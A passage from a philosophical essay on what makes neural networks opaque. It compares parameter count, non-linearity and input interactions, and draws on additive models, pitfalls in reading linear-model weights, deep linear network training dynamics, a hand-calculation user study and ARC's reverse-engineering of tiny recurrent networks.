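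Søgaard defines size as the number of parameters, so on his view the remedy for opacity is an approximation with fewer parameters. He proposes to choose the approximation by minimising its disagreement with the original network plus a penalty for every non-zero parameter. A heavier penalty makes the approximation simpler but less accurate. Pruning alone will rarely be enough. Researchers have removed 95% of the parameters from some networks with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million parameters would still have 50,000.

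Some parameters are much harder to understand than others, which is a problem for measuring opacity by counting them. Søgaard admits this in a footnote, noting that one architecture may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. By his count, certain problems with 16 inputs require 32,769 parameters in a network with one hidden layer but far fewer in a network with eight layers, whose parameters interact more. If only the number mattered, the deeper network would be easier to understand. He still maintains that opacity results from size "across such architectures", but does not say how to weigh a few parameters with complicated roles against many with simple ones.

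Size could instead mean the length of the shortest description that lets a person explain the model's outputs. A network with a million parameters might turn out to compute the absolute value of its input, which would make it large by parameter count but tiny by this measure. Ba and Caruana draw a related distinction between the complexity of what a model has learned and the size of the network that is best for learning it. Beisbart (2026) lists the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions of machine-learning models among the partial causes of opacity. If large networks have short descriptions that nobody has found yet, researchers could make the networks less opaque by finding them, without removing any parameters.

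If size means length of description, it no longer competes with non-linearity as an explanation of opacity. A stack of linear layers, however deep, collapses into a single matrix, which gives it a compact description. With ReLUs between the layers, the stack no longer collapses this way. It may have another short description, but no general method guarantees one. Søgaard could then be right that people fail to understand networks because the descriptions are too long, and Zerilli could also be right that non-linearity is a large part of why they are so long.

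## The view that non-linearity adds complexity, one source of opacity among several

Writing for engineers who want to make systems more transparent, Mann and colleagues list eight barriers, including complexity, to which non-linearity contributes. They ask which barriers a given system has and expect several to occur together, whereas Søgaard asks whether a property can make a model opaque by itself.

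### The eight sources

| Group | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural (the system's structure) | Complexity | a decision tree with too many nodes to take in |
| | Foreign representation | a network that responds to image patterns people find meaningless |
| Analytical (what the person examining it lacks) | Missing skills and background knowledge | a user who cannot program |
| | Missing tools | no software for finding out what a network's units respond to |
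| | Lacking resources | too little computing power, time or money |
| Socio-technical (the people and institutions around it) | Epistemic dependence | a programmer who relies on other people's code without knowing how it works |
| | Lost knowledge | old COBOL programs whose programmers are retiring |
| | Intentional concealment | a secret credit-scoring formula |

The socio-technical sources affect linear formulas as much as neural networks.

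A system's complexity depends on how many elements it has and how they interact. Mann and colleagues class non-linearity under interactions, with activation functions as their example. They also list feedback loops, which recurrent networks have. Ordinary software can also have complex interactions, because programmers patch it with makeshift fixes that later behave unexpectedly.

An activation function can make inputs interact even though it acts on one unit's total at a time, because that total combines several inputs. This is why the effect of debt on the bank's ReLU(income − debt) unit depended on income.

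Mann and colleagues take this idea from the study of complex systems in nature, where they consider non-linearity one of the most common properties but not a necessary one. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* reports that researchers still dispute which properties make a system complex and how to measure them. The paper associates non-linearity with sensitivity to small differences in a system's starting state, but a linear process can also magnify small differences. If two numbers double at every step, a gap of 0.001 between them grows to more than 1 in ten steps. Because the definition of complexity is disputed, whether a system is linear doesn't settle whether it is complex. In Mann and colleagues' scheme, a linear model with a million coefficients is complex because of its size alone.

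### Curvature and interaction

People often call a model "non-linear" either because its response to an input is curved or bent, or because the effect of one input depends on another. This table shows what happens to two small formulas when x₁ rises from 0 to 1.

| Formula | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = −0.5 | x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

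ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) are both non-linear. In the first, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output, so a reader can work out the effect of x₁ without knowing x₂. In the second, the same change adds between 0 and 1, depending on x₂.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, overlooks this difference. He writes that in a non-linear system the effect of changing an input depends on the values of all the others, but in ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) the effect of changing x₁ does not depend on x₂. He also writes that doubling an input to a linear system doubles its output, but if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, doubling x₁ raises x₁ + x₂ only from 2 to 3. Doubling every input would double the output, but that is also true of any ReLU network without biases, so it does not distinguish linear models from networks.

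To make two inputs interact, a unit must add them and then apply a non-linear activation function to the total. A weighted sum alone combines inputs without making them interact, and an activation function applied to a single input involves no other input. Doing both in that order always produces an interaction. To see why, suppose that σ(x₁ + x₂) could be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Raising x₁ by one would then change the output by the same amount whatever x₂ was. Since x₂ can move the total to any value, σ would have to change by the same amount from every starting point. The same argument works for steps of any size, and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines.

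In an ordinary network, nearly every hidden unit adds many inputs and then applies a non-linear function to the sum, which explains why so many authors treat non-linearity and interaction as the same thing. But interactions inside the network don't always appear in the output. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), for example, x₁ and x₂ interact in both units, and the interactions cancel, leaving x₁ + x₂.

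Some interactions between inputs are also easy to work around. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, adds up its weighted inputs to get a score, then converts the score into a probability with a sigmoid. An input that raises the score by one adds 23 percentage points to the probability if the score was 0, but only about 3 if the score was 3. The input's effect on the probability therefore depends on the other inputs, but a reader can avoid this problem by looking at the score instead. This works because the model applies a non-linear function only once, to the final total. A network with hidden layers applies non-linear functions to many totals, mixes the results and may repeat the process, so there is usually no score on which its inputs add up.

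### Additive models

An additive model allows curvature but not interaction. It has the form

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β is a constant and each input has its own curve. A neural additive model trains a separate small network to produce each curve. An explainable boosting machine builds the curves from many small decision trees. In both cases a person can plot the curves and see, for instance, that predicted risk rises slowly until age 65 and steeply afterwards. Grote, who gives a conditional defence of interpretable models in clinical medicine, mentions linearity and sparsity as structural properties that can make models "interpretable by design". Additive models are widely considered readable too, although they are not linear.

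Neural additive models also count against the view that opacity depends on the number of parameters. Suppose a model has 20 inputs and gives each one its own network with 5,000 parameters. The whole model has 100,000 parameters and many non-linear units, yet a reader can see what it does from 20 graphs, one for each input. The units inside each small network interact as in any other network, but the reader doesn't need to examine them.

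Whether this model counts as complex depends on what its elements are. If each unit is an element, there are thousands of them and they interact heavily. If each small network is an element, there are 20, and the model just adds their outputs. Mann and colleagues allow for this by saying that what counts as an element depends on the context. But then nobody can measure a network's complexity before deciding how to divide the network, and finding a good division may be most of the work of understanding it.

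The main limitation of additive models is that some tasks require interactions. Søgaard's task, for example, is to label red cylinders and blue boxes "1", and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". His small decision tree does this easily, but no additive model can. An additive model would give each colour and each shape a score, and answer "1" when the total passed a threshold. The red cylinder and the blue box would both need totals above the threshold, and the other two blocks would need totals at or below it. But each pair of blocks includes each colour and each shape once, so the two pairs have the same combined total whatever the scores are, which makes this impossible.

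Explainable boosting machines partly avoid this limitation by adding terms for selected pairs of inputs, which a person can view as coloured maps. Twenty inputs have 190 possible pairs, while 100 inputs have 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. A three-way interaction does not fit on a flat map. Pairs are unlikely to be enough for photographs, because a white pixel may belong to a dog or a snowfield depending on many of the pixels around it.

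Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If every applicant in a bank's records started work at 20, age and years of work carry the same information. Part of the curve for age could move to the curve for years of work without changing any prediction on those records. A reader would still know how the model calculates its output, but could not tell from the curves which of the two inputs matters to repayment.

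### How complexity combines with other sources

Mann and colleagues say more research is needed on how the sources of opacity interact and overlap, but they describe one such combination. When a system is complex and its representations are foreign to people, it may be unclear which parts of the model represent which parts of the world, and therefore how to use the model to explain anything. They call this link opacity and don't count it as a ninth source because it results from a combination of existing ones.

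Psychiatry provides an example, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes. Traditionally, a psychiatrist helps to choose which features of a brain scan a model should use, such as the thickness of the cortex. A neural network instead constructs its own features, known as embeddings, from the raw image. They may predict a diagnosis well even though nobody can say what they refer to. The psychiatrist can see that a number has gone up but not whether it measures the cortex, the patient's age or the make of the scanner. Layers of non-linear functions between the image and the embedding make it harder to find out, because the effect of any one part of the image depends on the rest. (How training gives hidden units this foreign content is a separate matter.)

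But complexity and foreign representation may not be necessary for link opacity. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations in the genome cause a disease. A decision tree might predict the disease from the mutations, and the biologist could read every branch, but would find the tree as opaque as a neural network because neither shows the mechanism. Sullivan (2022) argues more generally that a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon limits understanding more than the model's complexity does. If so, a linear model would not help the biologist either, because a coefficient for each mutation would not show what the mutation does in a cell.

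Complexity can also combine with a shortage of computing power. For example, a bank's model might take 60 yes-or-no answers about each applicant, and an auditor might ask whether it could ever approve someone who is unemployed. For a linear model, the auditor fixes the employment answer, sets each of the other 59 to whichever value raises the score most, and checks the result. If the model allows unrestricted interactions between answers, the best value for one may depend on all the others, and in the worst case the auditor has to try all 2⁵⁹ combinations, about 576 million billion. At a billion per second, that would take 18 years. A simple procedure would answer the question, but the auditor doesn't have the computing power to run it.

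Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that time can also be short because developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. They argue that an expert could understand the model in principle, but that the number of nodes, weights and connections makes this infeasible in practice. Interactions, like anything else that slows the review, make it more likely that the next version will arrive before the review is finished.

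Better tools can make up for some of this. Graphing software is enough to explain an additive model, but no equally simple tool works for every network whose inputs interact. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes that researchers use discovery strategies from the life sciences to work out how the parts of a trained network are organised. If they succeed, the network will become less opaque without any change to its size or activation functions.

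Opacity also depends on a person's skills. A loan officer can read a coefficient of −2 on existing debt without any training. If the bank uses a network, finding out how a little more debt would change one applicant's score takes some calculus, or a few lines of code that an engineer could write in a minute. For this question, the network is opaque to the loan officer but not to the engineer. Mann and colleagues note that most explanation methods are designed for computer scientists, which leaves people like the loan officer badly served.

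Opacity also depends on what people want to know. Facchini and Termine report that researchers who study human vision consider neural networks more transparent than systems of explicit rules. These researchers want to know how something built like a brain could see, and they can learn this from a network despite its non-linear units.

### Does complexity make a network less explainable?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) deny the seemingly obvious claim that complexity makes a network harder to explain. They examine four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and argue that, on all four, adding complexity to an explanation never stops it from being an explanation.

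Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account of explanation illustrates the argument. On this account, people explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and facts about the case. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. If a physicist replaces that law with a hundred more detailed laws that together imply it, the deduction becomes tedious, but it is still valid and relies on laws.

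Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network that classifies the density of breast tissue in medical images. They explain one classification by showing that it follows from the input values, the network's architecture, all its weights, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. They accept that complexity makes explanations harder to understand, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one.

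By contrast, Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects models to become harder to explain as they grow, perhaps intractably so. Much of this disagreement disappears if Sarkar means explanations that people can follow. Erasmus and colleagues can accept that complexity contributes to opacity, since opacity includes a lack of understanding.

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that they left out an influential account of explanation on which complexity does matter. According to Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving many different conclusions from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws explain so well because the same few principles cover planets, tides and cannonballs. The patterns must also restrict what can fill their blanks, since otherwise a bare logical form, such as "if p then q; p; therefore q", would seem to explain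 everything.

Prasetya grants that the breast-density network is strict, because only pixel values can fill its blanks. But the network does one narrow task, and Prasetya counts the information about its weights as a huge set of premises. He concludes that networks are explainable on the other four accounts but not on Kitcher's.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede in their reply, *Interpretability and Unification*, that adding a description of a network can make a body of theory less unified, but they answer that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation, just a less impressive one. They also argue that unification is a property of whole theories, and that AI research is unified to some degree. The same training method, gradient descent, features in the analysis of many different systems, and the architecture of the breast-density network can also sort photographs into more than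 1,000 categories. This second argument is less convincing, because the versatility of an architecture may help to explain why networks can learn so many tasks but does very little to explain why one of them gave a particular answer.

Prasetya's objection depends on treating the weights as premises. In Newton's case, he treats the masses and positions of the planets as values that fill the blanks in a few laws, not as further laws. Someone could treat a network the same way, with σ(Wx + b) as the pattern and different weights filled in at each layer. The network would then need very few patterns. If the weights count as premises, a linear model with the same number of coefficients has just as many. The activation function adds only one more, because hidden units normally all share it. The objection therefore counts against large models, whether or not they are linear.

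Páez thinks the claim that networks are always explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever caused the prediction, known or unknown. He considers the claim false if an explanation has to be a true description that someone can give, partly because nobody can verify a network's weights, since many different settings of them would predict about equally well. But this shows only that the training data do not determine the weights, which the developers can still read from the file that contains them.

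He has a better argument from Hempel's requirement that laws be general. A list of one network's weights is a collection of particular facts, so it cannot be a law. But the same is true of the coefficients in a linear regression, so this is not a problem with non-linearity either. Only one of these arguments applies to networks but not to linear models, namely that a network's non-linear transformations are so intertwined that nobody can relate its weights to the original inputs. That argument is about interactions, so it does not apply to an additive model, even a highly non-linear one.

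## Are linear models transparent?

If non-linearity were necessary for opacity, experts would be able to understand every linear model, regardless of how many inputs it had or what they were. Whether experts can understand a linear model depends partly on what they are trying to understand about it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three notions of transparency and argues that linearity guarantees only one of them.

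A model is simulatable if a person can grasp it as a whole and work through a prediction in a reasonable time. Zerilli borrowed this test for fathomability. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that training will reach a unique solution.

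Linear models become harder to simulate by hand as they grow. At five seconds for each multiplication, a person would need about 14 hours to score one loan application with a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs. A network with three inputs, four ReLU units and 20 parameters would take less than two minutes. Lipton suggests that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with very many inputs.

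Decomposability depends on the inputs. A weight of 0.3 is easy to interpret on body temperature but not on column 212 of an anonymised data set. Lipton is mainly concerned with heavily engineered inputs. In one comparison on clinical records, linear models came close to the accuracy of recurrent networks only by losing decomposability.

Linear models with engineered inputs are a weaker counterexample than they seem to the view that opacity requires non-linearity, because the engineering often introduces non-linearity. If an analyst gives a linear model the product of income and debt as an input, the model is linear in that product but not in income and debt. If the engineered inputs are weighted sums of the original ones, the weights can be multiplied through, as with stacked linear layers, to get a weight for each original input. A linear model with anonymised columns is a clearer counterexample,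 because it may contain no non-linearity and still nobody can tell what its weights refer to.

Inputs with plain names can have puzzling weights too. Lipton mentions that vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Suppose the risk is 4% for young people and 16% for old people, and the vaccine lowers both by two percentage points. If 10 out of 100 young people and 90 out of 100 old people have had the vaccine, the average risk is 12.8% among the vaccinated and 5.2% among the unvaccinated. A linear model whose only input is vaccination gives that input a weight of +7.6 points. Adding age as an input changes the weight of vaccination to −2 points.

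### A large weight on an uninformative input

Two inputs are enough for weights to mislead, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal s mixed with interference d from the heartbeat, while another picks up only the interference:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

Since x₁ − x₂ = s, a linear model recovers the signal perfectly by giving x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1. The weights are equally large, but x₂ carries no information about s, provided the heartbeat is independent of the signal. A neuroscientist who read the weights as a map of the signal would place half of it at the wrong sensor. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon using such a map to decide where to cut.

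A linear classifier can even give the larger weight to the uninformative input. In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ in the average value of x₁ but not of x₂, and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

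Someone who thinks that a stronger heartbeat lowers the output is wrong about the model's behaviour as well as about the brain. One therefore cannot defend the model as transparent by saying that only the conclusion about the brain is wrong. The weight of −1 is exactly the change in the output when x₂ rises by one and x₁ stays the same, but the heartbeat never changes x₂ alone. If d rises by one, both inputs rise by one and the output does not change. To avoid the mistake, one needs to know how the inputs vary together, and the weights do not contain that information.

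Haufe and colleagues propose a correction that adds it. They convert the table of weights W into a table of "activation patterns",

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹,

where Σₓ holds the covariances of the inputs and Σₛ those of the model's outputs. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) For a model with one output, each entry of A is proportional to the covariance between one input and the output. In the heartbeat example the output is s, so the entry for x₁ is positive and the entry for x₂ is zero, as it should be.

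A test of the correction used 100 simulated data sets with 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the recording, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. For three versions of logistic regression, the correlation between the weights and the signal's true pattern across the sensors was between 0.44 and 0.76 before the correction and between 0.96 and 0.99 after it. Sparsity did not solve the problem, since the version that favours few non-zero weights reached only 0.65 before the correction.

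Haufe and colleagues say that non-linear models have the same difficulty. People can still misread a linear model, but linearity lets them correct the misreading with a single formula.

### Weights that the data do not settle

When inputs duplicate each other, the data may not determine the weights at all. In the bank records where every applicant started work at 20, age always equals years of work plus 20, so three very different formulas give each of those applicants the same score:

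- 2 × years of work;
- 2 × age − 40;
- 100 × years of work − 98 × age + 1,960.

An analyst who saw only the last formula would think the bank heavily penalises age, and one who saw only the first would think it ignores age. The formulas give different scores when someone unusual applies. For example, a 40-year-old who started work at 30 would score 20, 40 and −960 under the three formulas.

If the inputs are almost duplicates, the data do determine a single set of weights, but a small change in the data can change the weights a lot. Suppose a model with no constant has to fit two examples with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and both targets are 1. The weights must be 1 and 0. Raising the second target by 1%, to 1.01, changes them to 0 and 1.

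In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) accepts that this fragility is a real problem but sets it aside because it concerns what people can learn about the world from a model. He asks only how well people understand the function that a trained model computes. Linear models do very well on that question, because anyone who knows how the model responds at one point knows how it responds at all others. Räz agrees with Lipton that more inputs make a linear model harder to grasp, but points out that this is true of every kind of model.

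Räz's subtitle, "Simple isn't easy", means that interpretability is hard to define even for simple models, not that linear models are hard to read. People understand a linear model through its formula and a decision tree through the way it divides up the inputs, and Räz could not find one mathematical property that explains both. Instead he identifies four things that make a model less interpretable: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complex interactions. A linear model of any size has no curves or interactions. Deep networks usually have all four problems, so comparing them with linear models cannot show which of the four makes them harder to interpret.

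### Training a model with two weights

Lipton considers the advantage of linear models in algorithmic transparency uncontroversial, because people can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. This requires that the inputs do not duplicate each other. But the claim covers only models with one layer of weights. Adding a second layer changes how training behaves, even without an activation function.

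Take a model with one input and one weight, y = wx, and another with two weights in sequence, y = w₂w₁x. Both are linear in x, and setting w = w₂w₁ makes them identical. Now train each on a single example with input 1 and target 1, measuring the error as half the squared difference between output and target. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight by a small constant η times the slope of the error with respect to that weight, in the direction that lowers the error. For the model with one weight, the error is ½(1 − w)² and the update is

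w ← w + η(1 − w).

For the model with two, the error is ½(1 − w₂w₁)² and the updates are

w₁ ← w₁ + ηw₂(1 − w₂w₁),

w₂ ← w₂ + ηw₁(1 − w₂w₁).

Multiplying out the update for w₁ gives w₁ + ηw₂ − ηw₂²w₁. The last term multiplies weights together, so the update is not linear in the weights, although the model is linear in x. If w₂ is zero, w₁ does not change, however large the error is. The table shows the output for an input of 1 when η is 0.1, the single weight starts at 0.0001, and the two weights both start at 0.01.

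| Steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.0001 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two weights | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

A model with one weight removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the target at each step, while a model with two weights barely improves for 30 steps and then learns most of the task in the next 30.

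The final weights also depend on the starting weights. If both start at 0.01, both end near 1, and if both start at −0.01, both end near −1. If they start at 2 and 0 and the steps are very small, they end at about 2.06 and 0.49. The product of the two final weights is 1 in each case, so all three models compute y = x.

A tiny difference in the starting weights can decide the outcome of training. Weights that start at 0.010 and −0.009 end near 1 and 1, while weights that start at 0.009 and −0.010 end near −1 and −1. If they start at exactly 0.010 and −0.010, both shrink towards zero and the model never learns the task. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) gives an example of this last kind.

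These outcomes are possible because hidden layers make the learning problem non-convex, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes. Roughly, the error no longer forms a single bowl. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the example perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), does not. In a model with one layer, the point halfway between any two perfect solutions is also perfect.

### Learning in deep linear networks

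Much larger networks can follow the same two-weight equations. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed this in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for networks with many inputs and outputs, a hidden layer and no activation function. They broke the relation between inputs and outputs in the training data into patterns called modes, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights are suitable, each mode develops independently and follows the equations above, with s in place of the target of 1.

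Each mode then has an S-shaped learning curve like the one in the table. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns a mode of strength 4 about four times as fast as a mode of strength 1. The total error therefore stays level for long periods and drops suddenly whenever the network learns another mode.

Researchers had seen such plateaus and drops in non-linear networks, where one might attribute them to the activation function. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves when they trained a linear and a non-linear network on the same 32 items, whose properties came from a branching tree of categories. They warn that the similarity probably depends on the task. According to the review chapter *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks in later work reproduced, at least qualitatively, several features of how children's concepts develop, including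 the gradual splitting of categories.

Non-linear learning is not always opaque, since Saxe and colleagues found an exact formula for the whole learning curve of a deep linear network. The formula is exact only for special starting weights, but it is a good approximation for small random ones. With arbitrary starting weights, the modes compete and the equations are hard to solve exactly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats deep linear networks as useful because they keep many hallmark behaviours of deep learning and people can solve them in special settings.

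The choice of starting weights matters more as linear networks get deeper. Saxe and colleagues trained deep linear networks to recognise handwritten digits. Deeper networks took longer to learn when the starting weights were drawn at random on a standard scale, but not when each layer started as a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. Both methods preserve a signal's size on average. But the product of many ordinary random matrices stretches a few directions greatly and shrinks nearly all the others, so most of the information needed for training fades before it reaches the early layers.

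Shamir studied an even simpler case, a chain of k single weights, and proved that under mild conditions and standard random initialization, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with k. Each weight's update is proportional to the product of all the other weights, which is tiny when there are many weights and most are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Experiments with layers of 25 by 25 weights suggested that larger networks can have the same problem.

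### Three proposed sources of learning opacity

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl ask why people do not understand how a network's weights change during training. This "learning opacity" is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it also covers, for example, how fast training converges. Stein and Raidl trace it to three properties of training: sensitivity to the initial weights, feedback, and sensitivity to the training data. They connect only the first to activation functions.

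Stein and Raidl draw their evidence on initial weights from two experiments. Glorot and Bengio drew the weights of networks with an S-shaped activation function from two uniform distributions of different widths, and the test errors differed by up to 12 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues started the same network from two normal distributions, and training converged from only one of them. Stein and Raidl attribute part of this to saturation. On the flat part of an S-shaped curve, a unit's output hardly responds to its input, so the weights leading into it barely change during training.

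Without activation functions, units can't saturate, but training is still sensitive to the initial weights. The deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues learned at different speeds depending on their initial weights, and Shamir's chains could learn so slowly that training would fail in practice.

Training the two-weight model can also become chaotic. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, calculate the largest step size η that allows training to converge. It is about 0.83 for weights that start at 2 and 0 and a target of 1. At this limit, starting points that are arbitrarily close together can lead to solutions with very different weights, or to the useless point where both weights are zero. Measuring the starting point more precisely does not make the outcome easier to predict. Training is much more stable with smaller steps.

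The difference of 12 points in test error would be harder to reproduce in a linear network. All the solutions that Liang and Montúfar describe have the same product w₂w₁, so they compute the same function and would make the same test errors. More generally, Shamir cites a proof that for standard measures of error, a deep linear network has no local minima worse than the best solution. If no inputs duplicate each other, the hidden layers are wide enough, and training finishes, the starting weights affect the individual weights and the training time but not the function the network learns, whereas in a non-linear network they can affect the function as well.

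Stein and Raidl use "feedback" to mean a loop between each weight and the whole network. A weight's update depends on the gradient of the error, which depends on all the weights, including the one being updated. They suggest that such loops may explain why researchers lack a tractable theory of how realistic networks learn. Without such a theory, researchers have to generalise from experiments, with the usual statistical pitfalls.

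This loop needs neither an activation function nor a second layer. In a regression with two inputs and target t, the update for w₁ is

w₁ ← w₁ + ηx₁(t − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂),

which depends on w₂, and the update for w₂ depends on w₁. Yet statisticians understand this process completely and can calculate where it ends without running it. Feedback alone is therefore not enough to make learning opaque. It is harder to analyse when the update equations are non-linear, and stacking layers makes them non-linear with or without an activation function.

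To illustrate sensitivity to data, Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which Bengio and colleagues taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its performance on new shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it was first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. In another experiment, Koh and Liang altered one training image imperceptibly, and after retraining the predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl point out that even experts cannot anticipate such effects by looking at the data.

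Linear models also depend on their data. With two nearly identical inputs, changing one target by 1% was enough to reverse the weights. But in an ordinary regression, a standard formula gives the effect of any change in the targets without retraining the model, so researchers can calculate an example's influence even when it isn't obvious. The order of the examples can still matter in some linear models, such as the perceptron.

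### Opaque training with a readable result

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how these systems learn. But their argument is about learning, and a deep linear network that is hard to understand during training can be easy to read afterwards. An engineer may not know why training stalled for an hour, or why one weight came out at 2.06 and another at 0.49, but can still multiply the layers together to find each input's effect on the output.

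Non-linear activation functions are therefore not necessary for training-opacity. Whether they are necessary for inference-opacity depends on whether a person has to take in everything that contributed to an output, as Søgaard requires, or only one input at a time, as Zerilli allows. The inputs to a linear model do not interact, but the model can still have a million weights and inputs whose meaning is unclear.

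## Can a small non-linear network be opaque?

A linear model can be hard to understand because it is large. If non-linearity also contributes to opacity, some non-linear networks might be hard to understand even when they are small. Søgaard, however, hypothesizes that no model is both small and inference-opaque. Researchers have tested whether people can understand small networks by having members of the public work through them by hand and having experts reverse-engineer them.

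### Working through a network by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Participants needed no knowledge of machine learning, because the survey led them through every multiplication and addition. They first worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one set of inputs. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier working but had no boxes for redoing it. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

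| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each task, and participants did not do significantly better than that with the networks on the changed inputs. The networks had at most 34 parameters, so even very small networks can be hard for ordinary people.

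Decision trees are non-linear and people did best on them, so non-linearity does not explain the ranking. Slack and colleagues suspected that the number of operations mattered, such as additions, multiplications and comparisons. People did get worse at decision trees as the number of operations rose, but the other two kinds of model showed no clear trend. Every network took more operations than any logistic regression, so the study cannot show whether people found networks harder because they were non-linear or because there was more to calculate. A logistic regression with about 20 inputs would have helped separate these explanations, but it would have taken up too much screen space.

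A ReLU can even make an answer easier to explain, as in one of the survey's example questions. The inputs are −85 and −17, and all three units in the network's last hidden layer output zero. Only a constant of −4.78 reaches the output, so the answer is "no". In the question, −85 then changes to −89. All three units stay at zero, so the answer is still "no", and anyone who sees this can skip most of the arithmetic. In a logistic regression, by contrast, changing any input with a non-zero weight changes the total.

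Psychologists have compared linear and non-linear relations more directly in function-learning experiments. Participants see one number, predict another, and then find out the right answer. They generally learn rising straight lines fastest, and they tend to extrapolate in a straight line beyond the range of the examples, so people seem to expect linearity. But most of these experiments use a single input, so they do not test interactions between inputs. Learning a relation from examples is also different from reading it off a model's weights.

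### Finding the second-largest number

Søgaard defines inference-opacity in terms of experts, so the failures of untrained people do not refute his hypothesis. A better test comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For example, the answer for 4, 9, 7 is "third".

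These networks are recurrent, which here means that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The hidden units start at zero. For each new number x, their values h change to

h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

After the last number, the network computes one output for each position, W_oh h, and the highest output is its answer.

| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC think it understands the network? |
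|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC explained the 10-parameter network by going through its linear pieces. There are six, each a wedge of the plane of possible inputs. In each wedge, the second output minus the first equals

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

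where a₀ and a₁ are positive. This should be positive if x₀ is larger and negative if x₁ is larger. In four wedges, it is enough to check which coefficient is bigger. For example, if x₁ is larger than x₀, both are positive, and a₁ is larger than a₀, the result has to be negative, which is correct.

The other two wedges contain the line where x₀ equals x₁, and the coefficients there must be almost equal for the answer to change in the right place. They differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network is wrong on a sliver of inputs. The explanation also covers these mistakes, since the sliver's width implies one error in about 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

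ARC then used the analysis to choose weights by hand that make no errors. The handmade network outputs exactly x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so it is linear despite its ReLUs, and a 2 × 2 table of 1s and −1s would compute the same thing. Comparing this linear model with the trained ReLU network is unusually fair because they do the same task almost equally well. Anyone can read the linear model at a glance, whereas explaining the trained network takes six cases. With only ten parameters in the network, size hardly explains the difference, so non-linearity made the trained network harder to explain, though not opaque.

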